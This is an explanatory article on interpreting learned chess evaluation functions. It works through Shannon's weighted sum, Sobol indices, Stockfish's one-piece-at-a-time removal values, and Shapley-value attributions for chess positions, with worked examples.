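# Explaining a learned evaluation function with sensitivity analysis and saliency maps, and the limits of both

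## Evaluation functions, search, and what it means to explain a score

An evaluation function maps a situation to a single number, the score, for how good the situation is. In chess, the situation is a position, which consists of the pieces on their squares, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king has lost the right to castle. Chess programs commonly give the score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. Others give White's chance of winning. Outside board games, there are evaluation functions that score a game screen or a written answer to a question.

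In principle chess needs no estimates of this kind. A machine could follow every continuation to the end of the game and work backwards to find out whether a position is won, drawn or lost. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of continuations from the starting position at about 10¹²⁰. A machine that got through one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He proposed an approximate function instead, which he wrote f(P), where the P in brackets is the position. It is a weighted sum:

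f(P) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is White's count of a feature minus Black's, and each w is the weight Shannon gave that feature. A queen has a weight of 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so each has a weight of −0.5. Mobility, the number of legal moves, has a weight of 0.1. The king has a weight of 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

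Such a function works only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, f(P) puts White a queen ahead, but that lead lasts only until Black's next move. So Shannon paired the function with a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. In his small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so the search scores nine positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. After White's three moves, those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Unlike a bare score, a search like this also produces a line of moves that a person can replay.

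### Named terms and trained parameters

In one sense, Shannon's function is its own explanation, because the score is a sum and each term's contribution is visible. Suppose White has a rook against Black's bishop and pawn, one more isolated pawn than Black, and 34 legal moves to Black's 28. Material contributes 5 − 3 − 1 = +1, the isolated pawn −0.5 and mobility +0.6, for a score of +1.1 pawns, or 110 centipawns.

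A learned evaluation function gets its parameters from training, which adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. A learned function can still be easy to read. Programmers have long tuned the weights of hand-written sums on databases of games, and the tuned sums are as legible as untuned ones. Neural networks, which became popular in chess programs in the late 2010s and are used in Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, are harder to read because they have a great many parameters, none of them labelled with a concept such as "mobility". Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, call a model a black box if its workings are too complex for a person to take in, even when they are open to inspection. By that definition, a chess network is a black box even if all its weights are public.

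Some related terms come from the training of agents, which are programs that act in a game or other environment. A value network is a neural network that estimates the future reward, or the chance of winning, from a situation, so it is a learned evaluation function. A policy chooses an agent's actions, or gives each a probability. A reward function scores states or outcomes, and training teaches the agent to maximise those scores, so a mistake in the reward function can affect everything the agent learns.

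### Three questions about one score

Someone who asks why a position scored +110 may want to know which inputs the score depends on, for example whether the knight on f5 affects it at all. They may instead want to know how the score would change if an input changed, for example if that knight stood on d4. Or they may want to know whether the reasons behind the score are good ones, for example whether a knight on f5 is really worth that much in this position.

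Shannon's formula is transparent enough that a reader can see exactly what the score depends on and how it would change, since each extra legal move adds 0.1. But the reader can't tell from the formula whether a legal move should be worth 0.1. Shannon described that coefficient as his own rough estimate, and he thought that chess principles in general were only statistically valid and that probably every one had counterexamples. Judging the 0.1 requires knowledge of chess or a record of how games ended.

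Sensitivity analysis and saliency maps directly address what a score depends on and how it changes. They help assess the quality of the reasons behind it only indirectly, when they uncover a dependence that looks wrong. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, observe that a strong dependence on an input deemed irrelevant may teach the analyst something about the system or may expose a conceptual or coding error, and somebody still has to work out which. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that nobody can establish from a predictive model alone whether a feature causes a change in the actual outcome. That takes further assumptions, for instance about which things cause which. If a network's score falls by 80 centipawns when the knight is removed, this shows how the network responds, but it doesn't establish that White's real prospects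 fall as far.

### The working vocabulary

A feature is an input, or a group of inputs, that the analyst treats as a unit, such as a pixel, a word or a chess piece. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more features, such as taking a knight off the board or blurring a patch of an image. To remove a feature, the analyst has to replace it with something. The baseline is the reference input that represents "feature absent", such as a black image or a board with only the two kings. The choice of baseline matters because black is also a colour, so the dark parts of a picture already count as "absent" against a black baseline.

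The gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input changes very slightly. It suits inputs like brightness, which can vary by tiny amounts, but works rather badly for chess pieces, since a knight is either on the board or off it.

An attribution is a number given to each feature, meant to measure its contribution to the output. Scholbeck and colleagues note that machine learning has no definition of a feature's true importance to check these numbers against, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared. A saliency map displays attributions as a heat map over the input. In the basic version for images, each pixel's shade shows how sensitive the output is to that pixel's colour values.

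### Local and global sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how an output changes when inputs vary. Engineers, hydrologists and economists used it on their simulations long before anyone applied it to neural networks, and Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a machine learning model is sensitivity analysis applied to a new kind of system. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) is more cautious. It acknowledges that the methods overlap but treats the fields as separate, partly because they handle the distribution of the inputs differently. This caution seems right for chess. An engineer who doesn't know next year's wind speed wants to learn how much of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from the wind. But the position of every chess piece is known, so the analyst has to decide how to vary the inputs, and the result depends on that choice.

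Local sensitivity analysis examines the function at one point, so it applies to questions such as why a particular position scores +110. Its simplest form is the derivative dy/dxᵢ, the slope of the output y with respect to a single input xᵢ. Global sensitivity analysis varies the inputs over all their possible values and measures how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for. It applies to questions such as how much knights affect the network's scores overall.

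Whether to vary one input at a time or several together is a separate decision from whether the analysis is local or global. In the one-at-a-time procedure, the analyst changes one input while holding the others at their usual values, notes the output, and restores the input before moving to the next. This is appealing because any change in the output must have come from the one input that moved. Morris's method, which screens many inputs with little computation, also changes one input per step, but it counts as global because it starts from many different points. Shapley values can explain a single chess position by adding pieces in many different orders, which is a local analysis that varies several inputs together.

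Saltelli and colleagues object that the one-at-a-time procedure leaves much of the input space unexplored. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube, with their usual values at its centre, every point the procedure visits lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs the corresponding share is only 0.25%, and a chess position can have 32 pieces. This does no harm if the function is linear, because the separate effects simply add up. The unexplored space also may not matter much to someone who wants a single position explained. The more important limit for that purpose is that changing one input at a time cannot reveal how inputs interact.

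### The product example

Two inputs interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each. The smallest example is a product:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is 0 at (0, 0). Raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both makes it 1. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, because the slope in the direction of x₁ equals x₂ and the slope in the direction of x₂ equals x₁. Changing one input at a time or taking the gradient would therefore suggest that neither input matters. A queen and a knight that threaten mate only together are roughly this kind of pair.

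The mistake reverses when we start at (1, 1) and use (0, 0) as the baseline. Removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 1, and so does removing x₂ alone. These effects add up to 2, but removing both inputs lowers the output only from 1 to 0. Shapley values are one way to divide that decrease of 1 between the two inputs.

A global analysis does find the interaction. Let x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each uniform on [−1, 1], and measure how much of the variance of the output belongs to each. The standard tool is the first-order Sobol index, which carries the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol':

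Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To compute Sᵢ, we average the output over all the other inputs for each value of xᵢ, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of y. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes Sᵢ as the fraction by which the variance of y would fall, on average, if xᵢ could be fixed.

For the product, fix x₁ at any value and average over x₂. The average of x₂ is 0, so the result is x₁ · 0 = 0 whatever x₁ was. The averages never vary, and S₁ = 0. By symmetry S₂ = 0. The output itself certainly varies: each input has variance 1/3 and mean 0, so the variance of the product is 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. When the inputs are independent, the shares of the single inputs and of their combinations must sum to 1:

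S₁ + S₂ + S₁₂ = 1

So S₁₂ = 1, and the interaction accounts for all the variance. A first-order index of 0 is therefore no licence to ignore an input. Fel and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, use the total index for that purpose. It adds to an input's own share every interaction the input takes part in, and here it equals 1 for both x₁ and x₂. (The totals can sum to more than 1, because each interaction counts once for every input in it.)

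All of this holds for one choice of ranges. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities*, work out the same product for inputs with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

S₁ = (μ₂σ₁)² / [(μ₂σ₁)² + (μ₁σ₂)² + (σ₁σ₂)²]

Their inputs are normally distributed, but the formula requires only independence. If both ranges shift from [−1, 1] to [0, 2], the means become 1 and the spreads stay the same. S₁ and S₂ each rise from 0 to 3/7, and the interaction index falls from 1 to 1/7, even though the function is unchanged. In their calculation, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 0.5 to 1, the first-order index can take any value from 0 to 0.8. Such an index depends on both the function and the chosen input ranges, so a report that gives only one of them is incomplete.

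Plots can also hide the interaction. A partial dependence plot shows the output against one input after averaging over the others, and for the product on [−1, 1] it is a flat line at 0. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) warn in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* that when an input has opposite effects in different regions, the effects cancel and the input appears to have no effect. They propose drawing a separate curve for each setting of the other inputs. For the product, these curves are straight lines through the origin with slopes from −1 to 1, which show that x₁ matters. They also measure an input's importance by taking the standard deviation of each curve and then averaging the results. This gives about 0.29 for x₁, whereas the standard deviation of the averaged curve is 0.

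The assumption that features are independent is the one that transfers worst to learned functions. Two chess pieces cannot share a square, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so varying such features freely soon produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues partly accept the argument that this is harmless because the output still accurately shows what the model does, but they doubt the usefulness of explanations drawn from regions where the model reflects nothing real. The argument seems sound enough for debugging the network but weak for learning chess from it. Scholbeck and colleagues add that some methods can partly avoid the problem by computing derivatives only where training examples are dense.

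## Stockfish: removing one piece at a time

From June 2021 to April 2026, Stockfish could print a one-at-a-time analysis of its own evaluation network. When a user set up a position and typed "eval", the engine drew a chessboard with a number under each piece. It found each number by removing that piece and scoring the remaining position, treating the network as a black box.

### How the network arrives at a score

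Stockfish's network is an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). The design comes from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish adopted it with version 12 in 2020. The inputs are zeros and ones, each showing whether a certain kind of piece stands on a certain square for a given king position. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the engine can update its previous result for the first layer instead of recomputing it. Speed matters because the search scores so many positions. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 gets through more than 500 million a second on the largest machines.

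In the 2021 design, the score is the sum of two parts, both computed from the first layer. The part Stockfish labels material goes straight from the first layer to the output. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, this shortcut helps the network learn positions where one side has more material. The part labeled positional passes through several small layers first. The labels are approximate, since the material part also depends on which squares the pieces occupy.

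The small layers come in eight versions, or sub-networks, and the number of pieces on the board decides which one the engine uses:

sub-network = (number of pieces − 1) / 4, rounded down

Sub-network 7 handles positions with 29 to 32 pieces, counting kings and pawns, sub-network 6 handles those with 25 to 28, and so on down to sub-network 0. Each sub-network also has its own material output.

### Remove, evaluate, put back

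The board of piece values arrived with a commit, a recorded change to the program's code, by Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*. The Stockfish source code of early 2026 still contains the loop:

1. Score the full position P with the network, without any search, and express the result from White's side. Call this E(P).
2. Go to a square. If it is empty or holds a king, move on to the next.
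3. Otherwise take the piece x off the board, leave everything else as it was (including whose turn it is), and score the position again. Call this E(P without x).
4. Report the difference, put the piece back and continue.

The value of a piece is therefore

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x)

A positive value means that removing the piece lowers White's score, whoever owns it, so White's pieces normally have positive values and Black's have negative ones. After a chess.com forum user asked why the pawns had different signs, PrettyHardy posted the source code comment that describes the method in *piece values NNUE of Stockfish 15.1*.

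### The position from June 2021

Sobczyk included a worked example with Black to move. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and Black has six pawns to White's five. Stockfish's older hand-written evaluation, which the engine still included at the time, scored the position at −1.00, a pawn's disadvantage for White, while the network scored it at +1.54, in White's favor.

Including the kings, there are 25 pieces, so the rule selects sub-network 6, which matches the printout. From Black's side, the material part is +0.57 and the positional part is −2.12, for a total of −1.54, allowing for rounding. Black's material edge adds about half a pawn to the network's evaluation of Black's position, while something about the placement of the pieces is worth about two pawns to White. The two parts add up to the score, but they don't show which pieces are responsible.

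The removals are meant to fill that gap. White's queen, deep in Black's position on d8, has a value of +12.4. Without it, White's score would drop from +1.54 to about −10.9. Black's queen on g6 has a value of −5.04, so without it White's score would rise only to +6.58. The printout gives only these values, but a chess player looking at the position can guess why they differ. White's queen pins the bishop on e8 against Black's king and also attacks a knight and a pawn.

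The oddest entry is Black's pawn on h4, at +1.17. Removing it lowers White's score to +0.37, so by this measure the pawn hurts Black. The pawn is the only thing between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, so without it the rook attacks the king.

Removing the pawn leaves White's king in check with Black to move, which the rules of chess do not allow because Black could capture the king. The loop skips kings but doesn't check whether the resulting position is legal, and the network evaluates it like any other. The +1.17 may still reflect something real about the blocked rook, but it comes from a comparison with a position that cannot occur.

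### Why the piece values do not add up

The 23 values printed on the board add up to about +16.2, which is too much for them to be each piece's share of the score. A position with only the two kings is a draw and should score about 0, so the shares should add up to roughly +1.54.

| Pieces | White | Black | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | +12.4 | −5.04 | +7.4 |
| Rooks | +10.84 | −7.91 | +2.93 |
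| Bishops | +9.33 | −4.94 | +4.39 |
| Knight | +3.71 | −4.82 | −1.11 |
| Pawns | +6.08 | −3.46 | +2.62 |
| All | +42.4 | −26.2 | +16.2 |

The trouble is that every removal starts again from the full board. Take two pieces, a and b. The effect of removing both splits exactly into two steps:

E(P) − E(P without a and b) = [E(P) − E(P without a)] + [E(P without a) − E(P without a and b)]

The first bracket is the value Stockfish prints for *a*. The second is the value of *b* after *a* has been removed, which Stockfish never computes. It instead prints the value of *b* with *a* still on the board. The two values of *b* are equal only if the pieces do not interact.

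Chess pieces interact constantly. If White's advantage in this position comes from an attack that needs the queen, both rooks and a bishop, then removing any one of them ends the attack, so the sum includes the same advantage four times. The single removals in the product example had the same flaw. This double counting may account for much of the +16.2, though the printout alone is not enough to confirm it.

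Removing one piece at a time can also understate a piece's value. A rook attacks White's knight on b6, and White defends it with the pawn on a5, the bishop on e3 and the queen on d8. Removing any one of these defenders leaves the other two, so none of their three values can include how much worse off White would be if the knight were undefended. Reading the pawn's +1.16 as its full worth to White would therefore miss that it helps defend the knight.

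Removing the pieces one after another until only the kings remain would give numbers that do add up, but they would depend on the order of removal. Shapley values deal with this by averaging over all orders.

### What a removal does to the position

Even if a printed value is read only as how much the score would change without the piece, it rests on some assumptions. One is that the network's output is meaningful for a position with a piece missing. Stockfish's developers trained the version 18 network on over 100 billion positions with scores from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Strong players seldom lose a queen for nothing, so such positions should be rare in records of good play. But a search follows bad moves as well as good ones and constantly reaches positions with a lost queen, and the direct route for material exists partly to handle lopsided positions.

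So the network's evaluation that White is losing without the queen is probably correct. The exact size of the deficit, which determines the value of +12.4, is less trustworthy, because whether White is 8 pawns behind or 11 hardly affects the choice of move.

Stockfish often used a different function for such positions. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, a commit message on a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, says that the hand-written evaluation was kept for positions "nearly decided based on material difference", where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. From version 16.1, a second, smaller network evaluated easily decided positions. The early-2026 loop used the large network for every position, so its score for a missing queen was probably not one the engine would have used in play.

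Removing a piece can also leave a position in the middle of a tactical exchange. Without Black's bishop on e8, White's queen gives check. Shannon used a search to settle unquiet positions like this one, but the loop doesn't search. This may partly explain why the bishop's value is −1.62, about half that of Black's other bishop.

The rule for choosing sub-networks introduces a smaller distortion. Removing any piece takes the count from 25 to 24, and (24 − 1)/4 rounds down to 5, so every value in the example is a score from sub-network 6 minus a score from sub-network 5. Sobczyk's printout lists the scores from all eight sub-networks for the unchanged position. From White's side, sub-network 6 gives +1.54 and sub-network 5 gives +1.60. If sub-network 5 had scored both positions, every piece value would be 0.06 higher. The difference is negligible for a queen, but it would raise Black's pawn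 on e5 from +0.12 to +0.18 and add about 1.4 to the sum over all 23 pieces.

The switch happens only when the piece count is 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 29, and the size of the resulting jump in evaluation will vary with the position. In this example, sub-network 7 returns −1.37 from White's side, which favors Black instead of White. But that sub-network is meant for boards with at least 29 pieces, and this one has 25, so the gap does not show how large the jump would be at 29.

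### The table of named terms

In 2021 the same "eval" command also printed a table for the hand-written evaluation. Like Shannon's function, this was a sum of chess concepts, only with many more of them and with weights that programmers had tuned over years of test games. It had thirteen terms, each with a middlegame and an endgame value. These are five of the larger or more familiar ones for Sobczyk's position, as White's total minus Black's:

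| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Eight other terms | +0.38 | −0.21 |
| Total | −1.03 | −2.14 |

Blending the two columns, with some further scaling, gave −1.00. A player can learn from this table that White is a pawn down and Black has dangerous passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), but White's pieces have more freedom to move. The terms add up, apart from rounding, and each refers to a concept a player can check against the board.

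The table and the board of removals even differ about the h4 pawn. It is one of Black's two passed pawns, so in the table it belongs to a term that counts 0.79 in Black's favour in the middlegame. In the board of removals, the same pawn counts 1.17 in White's favour. Neither printout is wrong, because they describe different functions, but for the same reason the readable table could not explain the network. The table explained a score of −1.00, while the network's score was +1.54.

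The network was also much stronger than the hand-written evaluation, by about 250 Elo points according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, a gap of 250 means that the stronger side scores about 81% of the points. By 2023 the developers had little reason to keep the hand-written evaluation. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, and removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo in test matches of 100,000 games each.

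The wiki dates the removal of the hand-written evaluation to August 2023, but it must have happened slightly earlier, because a commit by Buchwald (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*, dated 13 July, already cleans up after it. The first release without the hand-written evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. From then on, "eval" explained a score only through the board of piece removals and the split into material and positional parts.

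On 19 April 2026 the developer sscg13 (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510*, removed the board of estimated piece values from "eval" as well, and added information about the large and small networks. Two weeks later anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, removed the small network, partly because its evaluations seemed to be worse. The current release, Stockfish 19, followed in September 2026. Its "eval" no longer shows a value for each piece, and presumably shows only the remaining network's scores and their two parts.

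Anyone who wants the board can run an older version of Stockfish or repeat the calculation with any engine that scores positions. A browser extension for the chess site Lichess does the calculation through a command called /piecevalue, which its developer describes in *The REAL value of chess pieces*. With newer networks, removing a piece changes more of the input. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, so removing one pawn can also switch off several inputs that describe its relations to other pieces.

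### PAWN: predicting the value of a removal

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) used the same definition of piece value in *PAWN*, where they trained a neural network to predict v(x) directly from the position. Their E, however, is the score from a full Stockfish 17 search to depth 20, with up to 300 seconds per position, rather than the value from the "eval" command. A search can play out a check or a capture before scoring, which removes the problem with unquiet positions. But the values then also depend on what the search finds, so they no longer describe the evaluation network alone.

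The training data came from grandmaster games. One dataset covers 7,656 slow games from 2023 and contains about 12.3 million piece values. The other covers 6,925 games by Magnus Carlsen, some of them very fast, and contains about 11.7 million. Tang and colleagues skipped any piece whose removal would make the position illegal, so the h4 pawn in Sobczyk's example would not have received a value.

They compared two kinds of predictor. The simple kind receives only a piece's colour, kind and square. The fuller kind also receives a summary of the whole board in 512 numbers, which a second network produces. On games held back from training, these were the average errors in centipawns:

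| Dataset | Piece and square only | With the whole board | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games, 2023 | 77.99 | 65.45 | 16% |
| Carlsen's games | 83.19 | 72.67 | 13% |

Information about the rest of the board improves the predictions. In one example, Black has a bishop on g7 in two different games. White's pawns block it in the first, and it takes part in an attack in the second. The simple predictor gives both bishops −539 centipawns, whereas the fuller one gives −453 for the blocked bishop and −950 for the active one. But Tang and colleagues chose a few examples by hand and did not systematically test whether the predictions agree with chess judgement. The average error of 65 centipawns is also large for pawns, which make up more than half of the data and have a median value of about 150. Some of the error probably arises because the summary of the board leaves out whose turn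 it is.

Dividing the median label for each kind of piece by the median for a pawn gives 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and 5.14 for a queen. The first two are close to what chess books teach, but a rook normally counts as 5 and a queen as 9 or 10. Tang and colleagues suspect that the low values come from how Stockfish scales its scores rather than from the strength of the pieces. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied its centipawns to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Losing a knight can already leave a player likely to lose, so losing a queen instead would reduce the score by less than the usual piece values suggest.

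Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats each piece independently and ignores interactions. Training a network on millions of single removals cannot fix that, because the labels contain no information about interactions. The predictor may still help players, since it is much faster than running a search for every piece. But it is itself a learned function that returns a single number, so it doesn't tell a player why the active bishop is worth 950 centipawns, which is the kind of question the piece values were supposed to answer.

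## Chess positions: sharing the score among the pieces with Shapley values

Stockfish's "eval" command removed each piece only from the full board, and its piece values added up to far more than the score. A piece's Shapley value instead averages the effect of removing it across every combination of the other pieces. Shapley introduced these values in game theory in 1953. *TokenShapley* (2025), which applies them to text, describes their original purpose as dividing the gains of a coalition among its players. In chess, the players are the pieces and the gain is the score.

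### An average over orders of arrival

Suppose we remove every piece except the two kings, then put the pieces back one at a time, scoring the position after each. Each piece gets credit for the resulting change in the score. Since every step starts from the previous step's score, the credits add up to the full position's score minus the score with only the kings. Changing the order can change each piece's credit but not the total. A piece's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

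The usual formula groups the orders by which pieces are already on the board when piece i arrives:

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of pieces other than the kings, S is any set of these pieces that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the score with only the kings and S on the board. The second bracket is the credit piece i gets for joining S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the earlier pieces, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the later ones, and n! orders in total.

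The removal value that Stockfish printed, and that Tang and colleagues trained their network to predict, has the form of the term in this sum where S contains all the other pieces. That term has a weight of 1/n in each Shapley value, which would be 1/23 in the June 2021 position, since it had 23 pieces besides the kings.

The product x₁ · x₂ shows how the averaging handles an interaction. When the inputs change in turn from 0 to 1, the first to change gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 on average, and the shares add up to the output of 1. Removing one input at a time gave each input the whole 1.

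The attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. Completeness constrains only their total, so it doesn't guarantee that any one attribution correctly predicts how the output would change if the input were different.

### From centipawns to winning chances

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies Shapley values to single chess positions. It uses SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 for calculating or estimating Shapley values for any model. Spinnato always keeps both kings on the board and treats every other piece as a feature. The baseline is the board with only the kings, which is a draw.

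Centipawns make an awkward score to divide because they have no upper limit, and engines often give a forced mate an arbitrary, very large number. One mate among thousands of altered positions could then swamp the average. So Spinnato converts each centipawn score s into White's winning chances with the logistic curve that the chess site Lichess uses:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · s))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, +100 becomes 0.59, +300 becomes 0.75 and +1000 becomes 0.975. The first extra pawn adds nine percentage points, while a pawn on top of a ten-pawn lead adds less than one.

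When removing pieces produces an illegal position, as removing Black's h4 pawn did in the June 2021 example, Spinnato gives the move to the other side and, if the position is still illegal, scores it 0.5, as though it were a draw. Switching the turn can itself change the evaluation, and in a sharp position an extra move can matter more than a pawn.

Stockfish 17.1 evaluates the original position for five seconds and each altered position for a tenth of a second, with at most 10,000 altered positions per board. When there are more combinations than that, the method samples them, so the Shapley values are estimates.

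### Two rooks against a queen

One of the examples is small enough to work through by hand. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e4 and e3, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's move. Spinnato reports White's chances for all eight combinations of the three pieces:

| On the board with the kings | White's chances |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 |
| Rook e4 | 0.983 |
| Rook e3 | 0.980 |
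| Queen | 0.017 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Queen and rook e4 | 0.277 |
| Queen and rook e3 | 0.283 |
| All three | 0.500 |

Three pieces can arrive in six orders. If the rook on e4 comes first, White's chances rise from 0.500 to 0.983, so it gets +0.483. If the other rook comes next, it adds only 0.014, because White is already winning. The queen then brings the chances back down from 0.997 to 0.500 and gets −0.497. The other rows follow in the same way:

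| Order of arrival | Rook e4 | Rook e3 | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4, e3, queen | +0.483 | +0.014 | −0.497 |
| e4, queen, e3 | +0.483 | +0.223 | −0.706 |
| e3, e4, queen | +0.017 | +0.480 | −0.497 |
| e3, queen, e4 | +0.217 | +0.480 | −0.697 |
| queen, e4, e3 | +0.260 | +0.223 | −0.483 |
| queen, e3, e4 | +0.217 | +0.266 | −0.483 |
| Average | +0.280 | +0.281 | −0.561 |

Every row adds up to 0, and so do the averages, because the full position and the bare kings both score 0.5. Each rook gets about +0.28 and the queen about −0.56, so the two rooks exactly balance the queen.

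Removing one piece at a time from the full board gives +0.217 for the rook on e4, +0.223 for the rook on e3 and −0.497 for the queen. These add up to −0.057 instead of 0. The discrepancy looks small, but that is partly an effect of the scale. Running the logistic curve backwards turns the three removal values into roughly +250, +260 and −1,580 centipawns, which miss the target by more than ten pawns. (The conversion is rough, since rounding matters a great deal when the chances are close to 1.)

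Shapley values are useful for someone who wants to divide the whole score among the pieces and accepts this rule for dividing it. A player who wants to know the effect of losing the rook on e4 needs the removal value instead. Without that rook, White's chances would fall from 0.500 to 0.283, a loss of 0.217. The rook's Shapley value is higher, at 0.280, because in a third of the orders the rook is added first, to a board with no queen, where it wins the game by itself and gets +0.483.

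### Trapped rooks and pawns in the way

Most of Spinnato's other examples match what a chess teacher would say about the position. In one, each side has a rook and four pawns, and White's chances are 0.975. White's rook on b2 gets +0.56, while Black's rook on b5, hemmed in by pawns, gets −0.32. In another, a white bishop that can move from one side of the board to the other gets +0.36, and Black's knight gets −0.26. In a third, White's bishop is stuck behind pawns and gets +0.27, while Black's active knight gets −0.40.

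In all three positions, though, the piece with the larger value belongs to the winning side. Completeness requires the winner's pieces to outweigh the loser's, so a gap between a white rook and a black one could appear even if neither was trapped. Spinnato doesn't describe a test to separate the two explanations, such as moving Black's rook to an open square and seeing how much of the gap remains. Many of the averaged boards also lack some of the pawns that trap the rook, so the method may understate how bad the rook's actual position is.

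A more surprising case is a white pawn on f4. White is losing, with chances of 0.031, and the pawn's Shapley value is −0.16, so by this measure it helps Black. The pawn stands between White's rook on f3 and Black's king on f7, and Spinnato found that White delivers mate on several of the boards without it. In 2021, removing one piece at a time and evaluating with Stockfish gave the same kind of result for the h4 pawn, which also blocked its own rook's line to the enemy king. The two methods differ enough that their agreement suggests the pattern is real, though this is only one pair of examples.

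Spinnato also uses the values to compare engines. The position comes from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Stockfish estimates White's chances at 0.906, and Leela Chess Zero estimates them at 0.671. With Stockfish, White's rook on f6 gets +0.41 and Black's queen on h8 gets −0.30, while with Leela they get +0.35 and −0.35.

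Spinnato says the engines disagree most about these two pieces, but the engines' values for them differ by only 0.06 and 0.05. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, which makes 65,536 combinations, far more than the cap of 10,000. Without margins of error, it is hard to know whether gaps this small come from the engines or from the sampling.

### What the average leaves out

Spinnato acknowledges the method's limits. The values are averages over boards that mostly could not arise from the actual game, so they don't predict what would happen if a piece were captured, and they don't recommend a move. The method also can't value a king, because no engine will evaluate a board without one. In one grandmaster game in the paper, White's best move is a quiet king move to g1, but the method gives no value to the king, the piece that matters most for finding that move.

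The number of combinations doubles with every added piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, or 16,384 combinations, which take around five minutes on an Apple M1 Pro. The June 2021 position has 8.4 million combinations. Evaluating them one after another at a tenth of a second each would take nearly ten days, while single removals need only 24 evaluations. For the starting position of a game, the full calculation would take more than three years. Sampling makes the calculation feasible for crowded boards, but the estimates may miss combinations that matter.

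Stockfish spends the tenth of a second searching, so the method explains scores that reflect both the engine's network and its search. The f4 pawn gets its negative value because the search finds mates on boards without it, which the network alone might not have recognised. If a value looks wrong, a reader can't tell whether the network misjudged some of the boards or the search ran out of time. The same problem affects the comparison with Leela, because Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish in a given time.

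In another example, a white bishop pins Black's queen to its king. The queen's value is −0.23, smaller in magnitude than the −0.27 of Black's rook, which is a good hint that something is wrong with the queen. White wins by moving the king to h8, letting the queen take the bishop, and then giving mate on c8. A search can show that line, but a player who has only the four piece values must work it out.

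Spinnato ran no study with players, so it is unknown whether the hints help anyone learn chess. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested Shapley values systematically in a simpler game. He trained an AlphaZero-style network to play Breakthrough, where the pieces move rather like pawns and a player wins by getting one to the far side. He ranked the pieces with several attribution methods, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked piece, and let the network play the game out against itself.

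In roughly even positions, the player to move won 51% of the games when nobody removed anything. These were the results after a removal:

| Ranking method | Without the highest-ranked piece | Without the lowest-ranked piece |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece at a time | 31% | 46% |
| Shapley values from sampling | 38% | 58% |

The one-at-a-time method was somewhat better at finding the piece whose loss hurt most, which is reasonable because it measures exactly that. Shapley values were better at finding a piece the player could spare. Pálsson also ran a test that removed no pieces, checking how much importance each method gave the piece that was about to win in positions four half-moves before a win. Shapley sampling was among the best methods and did much better than removing one piece at a time, which was the worst. The extra computation therefore seems useful, at least in a game with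 one kind of piece, though it doesn't replace single removals.

### Dividing the score among concepts

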